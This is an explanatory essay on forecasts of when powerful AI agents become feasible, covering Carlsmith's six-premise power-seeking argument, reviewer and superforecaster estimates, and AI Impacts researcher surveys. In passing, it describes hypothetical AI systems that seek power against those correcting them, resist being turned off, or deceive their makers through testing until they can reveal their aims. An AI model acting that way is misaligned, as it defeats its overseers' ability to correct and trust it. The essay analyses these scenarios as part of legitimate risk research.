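# When will powerful AI agents be feasible and affordable? Surveys, forecasts and their use in existential-risk arguments

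## The claim that powerful AI agents will be feasible, and why it matters

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, and how likely it is to do so by a particular date. Forecasters include AI researchers answering surveys, economists, teams that extrapolate from the cost of computing, and generalists with a good record of predicting political events. Officials, investors and heads of laboratories use the results to plan. The forecasts also supply a premise for arguments that future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces what human civilisation could become. These arguments depend on the claim that somebody will be able to build such systems.

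Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stated that first claim explicitly and estimated its probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The paper examines the worry that a capable system that pursues objectives has a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any objective. If its objectives are wrong, it will work against the people who try to correct it. Carlsmith split this worry into six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Critics also use his version. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls it a leading formulation of the argument before criticizing it.

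| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
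| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This will scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The 80% in the second row, for example, is the probability of strong incentives *if* APS systems have become feasible. Carlsmith therefore calculated the probability that all six premises hold as 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He was uncertain about the total, which ranged from about 0.1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, and *Shorter version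 of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023) also puts it above 10%.

The total is the probability of the first premise multiplied by the combined probability of the other five, which is about 0.079. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's estimates for those five and is certain about feasibility therefore gets a total of 7.9%, while one who gives feasibility a 10% chance gets 0.8%. Greater confidence about feasibility alone could not have raised Carlsmith's total above 10%.

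In a talk to students, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith said he chose the year 2070 to remind listeners that they would probably live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. His reasoning doesn't depend on that particular year, though a later one would raise the probabilities.

### What counts as an APS system

Carlsmith defines a system as having *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done very well, give significant power in today's world. He lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system need not be good at everything. It may also consist of many smaller systems working together, as long as they more or less fully automate the tasks.

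*Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He thought several machines already met this condition in 2021: the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, their successor MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, and some self-driving cars. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills have predictable results, but they do not qualify because they use no model to choose actions. Carlsmith left two cases open: AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, and the text generator GPT-3. A language model does not qualify just because it writes an excellent business plan on request, since it may have no objective that the plan serves.

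The last condition, *strategic awareness*, requires the planner's model to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Such a system could work out about as well as a person what more computing power would let it do, or what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo doesn't meet this condition because it models only the game of Go. Carlsmith thought self-driving cars didn't meet it either.

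Carlsmith also thought that the AI systems of 2021 generally lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, a description that is less accurate now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a December 2025 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The evaluators estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It is hard to say whether a system like that already counts as APS, because Carlsmith described such systems but gave no test for identifying them.

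### How high the bar is

Carlsmith deliberately set this bar below "human-level AI", which he prefers to define as the point at which machines, without human help, can do almost every task better than people and at lower cost. Survey researchers call this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of it, ranging from doing most economically valuable work to automating AI research itself. A system that could plan better than any general and argue better than any lobbyist, but could not nurse a patient or repair a roof, might be an APS system but would fall short of HLMI.

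Carlsmith set the bar below matching people at everything because machines could disempower people without doing so. He accepted that, with this lower bar, some APS systems might pose little threat, even in large numbers. He wanted a condition that dangerous systems would have to meet, and he doubted that any threshold separates all dangerous systems from all harmless ones. Critics do not always use his threshold. When Thorstad describes how one might contest the first premise, he has the skeptic doubt that anyone could build systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity" by 2070. That is a higher bar than Carlsmith's, so a person could reject Thorstad's version of the premise and still accept the original.

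Not everyone agrees that the bar for APS systems is low. A commentary on the website LessWrong, *AI probability trees Joe Carlsmith 2022*, argues that an APS system is much more competent than the "AGI" in a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. That question requires a machine to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score 90% on a set of expert tasks and show general robotic skill, among other things. Beating the best human strategists and scientists does look harder. An APS system may therefore be harder to build than Metaculus's AGI but easier than HLMI, and a forecast for "AGI" is little help in judging the first premise unless we know which definition of AGI it uses. Forecasts for APS systems and AGI can differ widely. Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that one group of forecasters gave 80% to APS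 systems by 2070 and 40% to AGI by the same year.

"Financially feasible" is vaguer still. Carlsmith did not specify a price or a buyer, so the phrase could cover a single system that only a superpower could pay for, or require one that an ordinary company could afford. Those two thresholds could be reached years apart. HLMI at least includes a cost test, since the machines must work more cheaply than people. The vagueness also makes it easy to count doubts about cost under different premises. An earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), puts technological doubts under the first premise but financial ones under the second, on the grounds that nobody with the means to build such systems may have a strong incentive to do so. A reader who counts the same doubt about cost under both premises will end up with too low an overall probability.

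### Built, affordable, deployed, transformative

Capability, affordability, deployment and transformation are separate events with separate dates, and forecasts often give the date of one as the date of another. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that runs drug research better than any human team. At first, a single run might cost more than any drug company would pay. Once the price falls, companies could afford the system, but regulators, habit or mistrust may still keep it out of their laboratories. Its effects on the number of new drugs and on who has a job would appear only some time after companies adopt it.

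Sarma and colleagues separate three of the four, leaving out affordability. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The length of the gaps is uncertain. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, because software spreads over existing networks. Its fast adoption is weak evidence about the last gap, however, because many people can try a product long before it changes what an economy produces.

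Sarma and colleagues themselves blur this distinction when they describe one survey milestone, the full automation of labour (FAOL), as requiring "economic deployment". But the survey asked when, for every occupation, machines *could* be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a question about capability and cost.

Carlsmith's first premise covers only capability and affordability. The second covers whether anyone has a strong incentive to build the systems, and his estimates imply a 13% chance that APS systems are feasible but this incentive never appears. The third and fourth premises bring in deployment. He left social transformation out of his definition of APS systems because he is trying to predict it. A forecast of when AI will transform the economy therefore bears on the first premise only indirectly, because the systems might be feasible much earlier than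 a late forecast suggests.

### Probabilities, medians and superforecasters

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, and it can be scored once the outcome is known. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* gives the example of a forecaster who put a 60% chance on Bashar al-Assad still being president of Syria at the end of 2016. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster would score (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 if Assad stayed and (0 − 0.60)² = 0.36 if he fell. A single result reveals little, because events with a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. Judging a forecaster's skill takes many settled questions, and no such set exists for the arrival of APS systems.

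A forecaster can give, for each year, the probability that an event will have happened by then. These probabilities form a cumulative probability curve, which can rise or stay level but never fall, and which need not reach 100%. The forecaster's median date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, meaning that the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never. "Median" also means the middle answer in a group of people, so a survey may report the median of many medians. Carlsmith's 65% is the height of his curve at 2070. Two people with the same median date can give different probabilities for 2070. For example, if both name 2050 as their median, one might give 60% by 2070, thinking that the problem may prove intractable if it has not been solved by mid-century, while the other gives 90%.

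Superforecasters are people selected for the accuracy of their forecasts, mostly on short-term questions about geopolitics. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a series of forecasting tournaments by a wide margin. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, superforecasters were the top 2% of its participants and typically stayed in that group from one year to the next, which luck alone would not produce. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later compared superforecasters with users of its public site. Its *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) reports that the superforecasters' error scores were about 36% lower. The company was evaluating its own product, but the persistence from year to year also suggests that superforecasters are skilled. Neither finding covers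 questions that take decades to settle, which Carlsmith has given as one reason not to simply defer to superforecasters on AI.

### Where the 65% came from

Carlsmith spent most of his report on the later premises and only a few paragraphs on the first. He wrote that the 65% came mainly from his own subjective forecast of AI progress, which he did not set out, and he invited readers to substitute their own figure. His sources included a model by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, which starts from estimates of the human brain's computing power and extrapolates trends in machine learning. The model put the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 at more than 65%. He also drew on Metaculus, where in April 2021 the median forecast was a 54% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and the median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038.

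The remaining source, a 2016 survey of AI researchers, conflicted with the others. Depending on how the surveyors put the question, the median researcher put the chance of HLMI by 2066 at a little over 30% or a little over 50%, and the chance of full automation of labour by the same year at 3% or 10%. These answers are hard to reconcile, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Carlsmith called the researchers' views "notably inconsistent" and advised against giving the specific numbers much weight.

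The first premise therefore rested on surveys and forecasts from the start, none of which covered APS systems. Cotra's model concerned transformative AI, Metaculus used its own definitions, and the surveyed researchers answered questions about tasks and occupations. Carlsmith had to translate these results into a probability for his own milestone, and he did not show the steps. If APS systems are easier to build than HLMI, their probability should be higher than the survey's figures for HLMI, as his is, but how much higher is a matter of judgement. His sources were also not fully independent of him. Cotra's model came from his own employer, and he acknowledged that he and the people he discussed these issues with most were heavily selected for being worried about them.

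He was firmer about the lower limit. A probability below about 10% struck him as "weirdly confident", and he argued that the difficulty of forecasting does not justify treating the chance as very small. That is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the premise because the future is unknowable, but it does not answer someone who has looked at the same evidence and puts the probability at 35%. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys of researchers, Metaculus forecasts and models like Cotra's have all moved towards earlier dates since 2021.

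## Direct forecasts of the claim by reviewers and superforecasters

Carlsmith based his 65% on forecasts of other milestones. Two groups have since judged the feasibility premise as he worded it: twelve people who reviewed a draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy, and the superforecasters whom Good Judgment recruited in 2022. Both groups' medians were close to his estimate. The median reviewer gave APS systems a 70% chance of being possible and financially feasible by 2070, and the median superforecaster, working alone, gave 67.5%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to over 99%.

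### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy sent the reviewers a questionnaire that repeated the three-part definition of an APS system, invited objections to it, and asked for a rough probability. The instructions described the claims as "imprecisely operationalized" and requested only a loose sense of how likely each one seemed. A footnote offered bets as one way to interpret the numbers. On that reading, a person who answers 25% would be equally happy with a prize that pays out if APS systems become feasible in time and with a one-in-four chance of winning the same prize in a lottery.

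The reviewers included four academic philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace) and five people who work on AI safety, governance or forecasting (Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares). Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. Two reviewers were anonymous, and an academic economist declined to publish a review in this format.

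| Reviewer | Probability that APS systems are feasible by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% |
| Garfinkel | 30% |
| Tarsney | 55% |
| Lifland | 65% |
| Nanda | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% |
| Thorstad | 75% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% |
| Soares | 85% |
| Anonymous software engineer on an AI research team | 90% |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | over 99% |

The last entry is doubtful. Carlsmith noted that the computer scientist may have meant "over 0.99%", or more than about 1%. That reading would lower the median of the twelve answers from 70% to 65%.

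A high estimate of feasibility doesn't indicate that someone accepts the whole argument. Thorstad, one of its firmest critics, thought feasibility more likely than Carlsmith did. His estimate on timing differed from Kokotajlo's by only two percentage points, but they disagreed about nearly all the later steps in the argument.

All the reviewers had seen Carlsmith's 65% before they gave their own figures. Lifland and Nanda gave the same figure, and four others repeated his 80% for the next premise. Aschenbrenner responded to Carlsmith's numbers directly, writing that 65% seemed too high and 80% seemed right. Some of the agreement in the middle of the table may therefore come from reviewers starting with Carlsmith's number and adjusting it.

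### Why some answers were low and others high

Much of the disagreement is about whether planning and strategic awareness come with high capability or need a separate, later advance. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expected a later advance. He considered APS systems much less likely than human-level AI in general, and thought most of the difficulty lay in strategic awareness. It required long-range planning, which seemed to him much harder to achieve than a human-level language model.

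Aschenbrenner was picturing a system that could deceive its makers for years, seeming harmless through testing and wide deployment until it had enough power to reveal its real aims. Carlsmith replied that he was forecasting something beyond human-level language models, but that he had more than deception in mind. The definition supports Carlsmith, since strategic awareness doesn't require a ten-year plot. So Aschenbrenner was partly answering a harder question when he gave his 25% estimate. He also said he was not an expert on the subject.

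Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, expected sufficiently capable AI systems to plan without anyone having to add that ability. His example is a system that can design a microscopic machine to do a specific job in the real world. He argued that the system must already be concentrating on the consequences of its choices to find a design that works, and he counts that as planning in pursuit of an objective.

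His 85% is hard to compare with the other answers, however, because he said he was using his own concept instead of Carlsmith's. He meant systems that can reason long and deep enough to reach dangerous technologies such as nanomachines, and he gave little weight to strategic awareness. Giving that condition little weight makes the milestone easier to reach, but requiring so much technical ability makes it harder, and it isn't clear which change matters more.

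Garfinkel gave no reason for his 30%, but his comments on the definition in *Alignment report reviewer questions* suggest one. He pointed out that tasks like engineering are mostly done by large networks of people and tools, such as the thousands of people with different skills who developed the International Space Station. He expected machines that took over such work to be similarly spread out, and he suggested a definition that would exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models. Carlsmith's definition includes such a network, so anyone who excludes it is using a stricter definition and should give a lower probability.

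Garfinkel also considered it an open question whether simple neural networks become powerful planners just by being larger and training for longer. He thought the most relevant evidence would be models that did dramatically better when they had more "time to think". Reasoning models released since 2024 do much better on hard problems when they can work on them for longer, so if this doubt was a reason for his 30%, that reason is now weaker.

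Garfinkel also proposed a simpler definition: a system that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that he had meant to measure "advanced" capability against the world of 2021. A system that would have been powerful then still counts, even if defences have improved so much by the time it exists that it can't gain much power. The feasibility premise is therefore easier to satisfy than it may look, because the standard stays fixed while technology improves.

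Wallace, who gave the lowest answer, expected progress to take longer. He suspected that working out how to build an APS system is closely connected with understanding its goals and motivations, and he doubted that developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. These were mainly objections to Carlsmith's views about safety, but they also fit a late date because they suggest that the methods of 2021 would need to be replaced, not just scaled up. However, the software engineer who answered 90% raised a similar possibility, that capabilities cannot grow much further without better control over what AI systems decide, so we can't infer from this idea alone when APS systems will arrive.

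Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, which is surprisingly early given his probability of only 77% by 2070. If both figures refer to APS systems, he assigned 50% to their arrival by 2030, another 27% to the following forty years, and 23% to "later or never". Someone could consistently hold this view if they thought the current approach would either succeed soon or hit an obstacle that nobody knows how to remove. We therefore can't infer much about when a person expects APS systems from their probability for 2070 alone.

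### The superforecasters working alone

The Good Judgment project began with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the funding. It lists a contract of $231,000, which also paid for forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, each working alone, reviewed Carlsmith's report and completed nearly the same questionnaire as the earlier reviewers. Ten had declared some expertise in AI and eleven had not. Carlsmith published the individual answers, so the two subgroups can be compared.

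| Feasible by 2070 | AI expertise (10 people) | No AI expertise (11 people) | All 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Mean | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Lowest and highest | 9% and 91.5% | 5% and 90% | 5% and 91.5% |
| Answers of 35% or less | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Answers of 80% or more | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The individual answers give little support for the idea that people who know more about AI expect APS systems sooner, even though the medians of the two subgroups are 15 points apart. If we pick one person at random from each subgroup, the one with AI expertise gives the higher answer 58% of the time, counting ties as half. We would expect 50% if the groups didn't differ, and chance could easily produce 58% in groups this small. Answers differ far more within each subgroup than between the two.

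None of the superforecasters answered between 35% and 60%. A third thought APS systems unlikely by 2070, nine thought them very likely, and only five answered between 60% and 70%. Few of the answers were therefore close to the median of 67.5%. None matched Carlsmith's exact figure, so there is less sign of people copying his number than there was among the reviewers.

The highest answer, 91.5%, is an average of two forecasts by one forecaster with AI expertise. This forecaster answered each question twice because "strategic awareness" seemed open to two definitions, and Carlsmith averaged the answers. It is unknown how many others noticed the ambiguity or which definition they chose.

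The reasoning behind the low forecasts is also mostly unavailable to the public. Of the ten superforecasters with AI expertise, four kept their written reviews private, including two of the three who gave the premise a probability of 35% or less.

### From 67.5% to 80%

Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and change their answers. Twelve more superforecasters joined them. In May 2023 Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round of updates and took the median of everyone's latest forecast, which was 80%.

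This second figure comes largely from the same people as the first, after they had talked to each other. Citing 67.5% and 80% as separate findings in favour of the premise counts those people twice. Discussion may have improved the forecast, since a team can catch a member who has misread the definition or overlooked some evidence. But it can also spread one persuasive member's mistake to everyone else, so agreement among 33 people who had discussed the question is weaker evidence than agreement among 33 who had not.

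We also can't tell how much of the rise came from discussion. Some of it might have come from the new members. If eight of the twelve newcomers had answered 80%, the median of all 33 would have been 80% whatever the other four said, even if none of the original 21 had changed their minds. New evidence also appeared between the two rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. There was no comparison group that could separate the effects of discussion, new members and new evidence.

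In Carlsmith's own calculation, putting 80% in place of 65% would raise the total only from about 5% to about 6%.

### 80% for APS systems, 40% for AGI

In the same project, Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether AGI, defined as software that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, would exist by certain dates. The final median forecasts were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. These are lower than the 80% but don't contradict it, because the AGI question covered every human job. The superforecasters thought it very likely that machines would outdo the best humans at some powerful tasks by 2070, but more likely than not that AGI would still not exist.

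This definition of AGI is stricter than Carlsmith's definition of APS systems in three ways. AGI must be able to do *every* job, while APS systems need only do *some* set of powerful tasks. AGI must also meet a strict price limit, and Carlsmith set none. Finally, AGI must exist, while APS systems need only be feasible, so a ban on building such systems could keep AGI from existing without making APS systems any less feasible.

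AGI in this sense would plausibly bring APS systems with it, because the jobs it can do include those of scientists, generals and political strategists. If so, a person who accepts both medians must also accept the following probabilities for 2070.

| | AGI exists | AGI does not exist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| APS systems not feasible | 0% | 20% | 20% |
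| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

That person thinks there is a 40% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 without AGI. If we learned that APS systems had become feasible by then, the chance of AGI by the same date would be 50%. Both figures assume that AGI brings APS systems with it. Without that assumption, the chance of APS systems without AGI is between 40% and 60%.

Carlsmith accepts that the two figures are compatible but leaves open whether the differences in definition justify so large a gap. They may not, because his list of powerful tasks includes scientific research and engineering. If machines could do those better than the best humans by 2050, for example, they would have twenty years to help invent better robots and cheaper software, and might fairly soon be able to do the remaining jobs too. To defend a 40-point gap, a forecaster has to think that APS systems may well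 arrive close to 2070, that their inventions would spread slowly, that governments might forbid AGI, or that the first APS systems would excel at something narrower than research and engineering.

The definition permits that last possibility, since a system that plans, understands power and surpasses every human at hacking or persuasion might count as APS and be no help in designing a robot. If such systems count, the 80% covers many systems weaker than those people usually have in mind when they worry about losing control. A forecaster who interprets the definition as a low bar should give feasibility a higher probability and later disaster a lower one, and the superforecasters' answers differed from Carlsmith's in both of these ways.

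Aschenbrenner put the milestones in the opposite order, with APS systems arriving after human-level AI. On that reading of the definition, 80% for APS systems and 40% for human-level AI would contradict each other. The superforecasters' answers are consistent only if most of them thought APS systems would be easier to achieve.

The 40-point gap between the medians may exaggerate how far apart individual forecasters placed the two milestones, because each median is calculated separately. For example, suppose three people gave APS systems 80%, 85% and 30%, and gave AGI 70%, 40% and 20% respectively. The medians would be 80% and 40%, as in the Good Judgment project, but two of the three people would have a gap of only ten points. Finding the typical gap would require comparing each person's own two answers.

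### How much weight the answers can bear

Open Philanthropy approached the twelve reviewers and paid for the contract under which the 33 superforecasters worked. Neither group was a random sample, so their medians can't be used to estimate what AI researchers, or forecasters in general, believe. The funding is a reason for caution, but there is little sign that it led to agreement with Carlsmith, since the superforecasters put the overall risk at about a fifth of his figure.

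A more serious weakness is that the participants weren't all forecasting the same thing. Aschenbrenner imagined years of deception, Soares used a concept of his own, and one superforecaster found two meanings in a single condition. Lifland and Thorstad asked for more clarity about strategic awareness, and the anonymous computer scientist was hesitant about the whole definition. Some of the gap between 5% and 99% must come from disagreement about what the words mean. A sharper definition might narrow the range a good deal, or it might reveal disagreement among people who gave the same number.

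The answers are also old. Aschenbrenner gave his views as of July 2021, and the superforecasters made their last updates in May 2023. The evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks of nearly five hours came two and a half years later. Since other kinds of forecast have moved towards earlier dates, the same people would probably give higher probabilities today. We don't know how much higher, but those who had already said 90% could not raise their answers by much.

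Later forecasts cannot simply replace these, because the definition of AGI may differ. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI by the share of non-physical work a system can do and what it costs to run. The institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters, and its superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AGI exists. Good Judgment's figure for AGI by 2100 was 60%. The newer figure could be higher because its definition is easier to meet, as well as because AI has progressed.

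## Large surveys of AI researchers

Carlsmith's reviewers and Good Judgment's superforecasters totalled 45 people, all picked by Open Philanthropy or its contractor. Surveys of AI researchers include many more people, who are selected by a rule, usually that they recently published at a leading conference. However, the survey questions are about HLMI and full automation of labour (FAOL), not APS systems. Researchers give such different dates for those two milestones that the same survey can support the feasibility premise or leave it in doubt, depending on which milestone is used.

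In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 colleagues in Britain and the United States when machines would match an adult human. Most expected it to take at least twenty years. By January 2015 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best known of these surveys in 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by some time between 2040 and 2050. But they defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. Many respondents had also attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, and people who attend AGI conferences probably take AGI more seriously than their colleagues do.

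### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. More than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences answered the latest survey, in December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median researcher in that survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. (OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026.) In the 2023 survey, the same milestone had an even chance of being reached by 2050, so researchers apparently did not think a year of progress had brought it closer. The two dates are only roughly comparable, because 2054 is a median and 2050 comes from a curve that combines everyone's answers.

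*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives detailed results for HLMI and FAOL in 2022 and 2023 and compares them with 2016. In 2016 and 2022, the team invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more conferences and journals and collected 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They offered each person $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

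No participant saw every question. The survey software assigned people at random to different topics, so in 2023 there were 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. It also assigned half the participants to fixed-years questions and half to fixed-probabilities questions, and kept each person on the same format throughout. Random assignment is the most valuable feature of the design because large groups should then contain the same mix of people. If two of them give different dates, the cause is almost certainly the question.

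The survey defined HLMI as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Participants had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and "think feasibility, not adoption". They also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which rules out, for example, a world war or a collapse of research funding.

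The definition of FAOL applies the same test to occupations. An occupation is "fully automatable" once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations. The survey gave the same instructions about juries and feasibility, but it did not ask participants to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

For 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, the survey used a looser standard that did not require machines to be cheaper than people. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. This resembles the most generous reading of Carlsmith's "financially feasible", which requires only that somebody very rich could pay.

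### What the researchers expected

| Survey | People invited | Replies (response rate) | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | A random half of authors from the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | Authors from six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

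The 2023 aggregate forecast also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so respondents may not have named any of these years themselves.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. The wider invitation list does not explain the change, because the 2023 participants who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

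It is less clear that researchers had revised their views about particular abilities. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both years, and the expected dates came forward by one year on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were already expected within a decade, so their dates could not come forward by much. Still, the date for "every task" came forward by thirteen years while the dates for specific tasks came forward by an average of one, which looks more like a change in general outlook than a sum of many small corrections.

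Of the 18 tasks with forecasts from 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though HLMI had an earlier one. Part of the shift arises because a person answering in 2023 could not give a date in 2018, even for something that machines could arguably do already. But the pattern gives no reason to think that participants date HLMI by estimating when machines will manage each of the hardest tasks and choosing the latest date.

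Individual forecasts varied widely around the aggregate. Participants seem to have been only partly aware of this, since 44% thought they did not disagree much with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

The 2023 curve for HLMI passes 50% in 2047 and can only rise after that, so it is above 50% in 2070. If APS systems are easier to build than HLMI, as Carlsmith intended, a reader who trusts this curve should think the premise that they will be feasible by 2070 is more likely true than not. The FAOL curve is between 10% and 50% in 2070, so it sets a much weaker lower limit on the premise's probability. It does not count against the premise, because APS systems could arrive long before machines can do every job. Carlsmith had the same difficulty with the 2016 survey, where the two curves also gave very different lower limits.

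The 2023 survey came closest to covering APS systems in its questions about the traits of the most advanced AI systems in 2043. About 82% of participants thought it likely or very likely that at least some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median participant gave less than an even chance that some would "take actions to attain power", the lowest answer for any of the eleven traits. This last result is relevant to Carlsmith's later premises, because a system that understood how to gain power would meet his condition of strategic awareness even if it never tried to gain it.

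### Asking for a year or for a probability

Participants given fixed-probabilities questions estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Those given fixed-years questions estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. For FAOL, the last interval was 50 years. The 2016 survey used 40 by mistake, and the team kept it so that the results would stay comparable. In both formats, the answers are three points on a cumulative probability curve, and a person with settled views would give the same curve either way.

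The two formats produced very different forecasts. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, and the fixed-years group within 34 years, by 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the 13-year shift that made the 2023 survey newsworthy. That shift was still real. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the combined forecast of 2022, which put it 37 years away. The team also tested the change among fixed-probabilities participants alone and found it far too large to be chance.

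Nobody has shown why the format matters so much. One plausible reason is that asking for the year when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will reach 90%. A doubter could answer "never", and some did, but that means rejecting the question's premise. A person who has to give a percentage for a particular year can express doubt by giving a low number. The fixed-years format may also bias answers, because someone with no firm view may pick a cautious figure such as 10% for the first interval and then go up in modest steps.

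Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the same paper, say they do not know which format is more accurate. For the feasibility premise, though, there is some reason to prefer the fixed-years format, because Carlsmith used it when he asked how likely APS systems are by 2070. The combined date of 2047 is partly based on the other format, which makes HLMI look closer. Both 2047 and the fixed-years date of 2057 fall before 2070, so either one supports a probability above 50%, but the choice affects how far above 50% a reader should go.

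*Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2022), reports a survey from late 2019 that found the format effect independently. The questionnaire went to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. Of the factors examined as predictors of a person's forecast, including their career, only the question format was statistically significant, which shows that people do not hold these dates firmly.

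Zhang's team also resurveyed 49 people who had answered the AI Impacts survey three years earlier. As a group, they had first given an even chance of HLMI by 2062, and now they gave an even chance by 2076. Their expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57 while language models were improving quickly. With only 49 people, the change could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that researchers had become more sceptical. But it does show that a group of experts can shift its forecast by fourteen years without any obvious cause, about as much as the whole field's forecast shifted between 2022 and 2023.

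### Tasks or occupations

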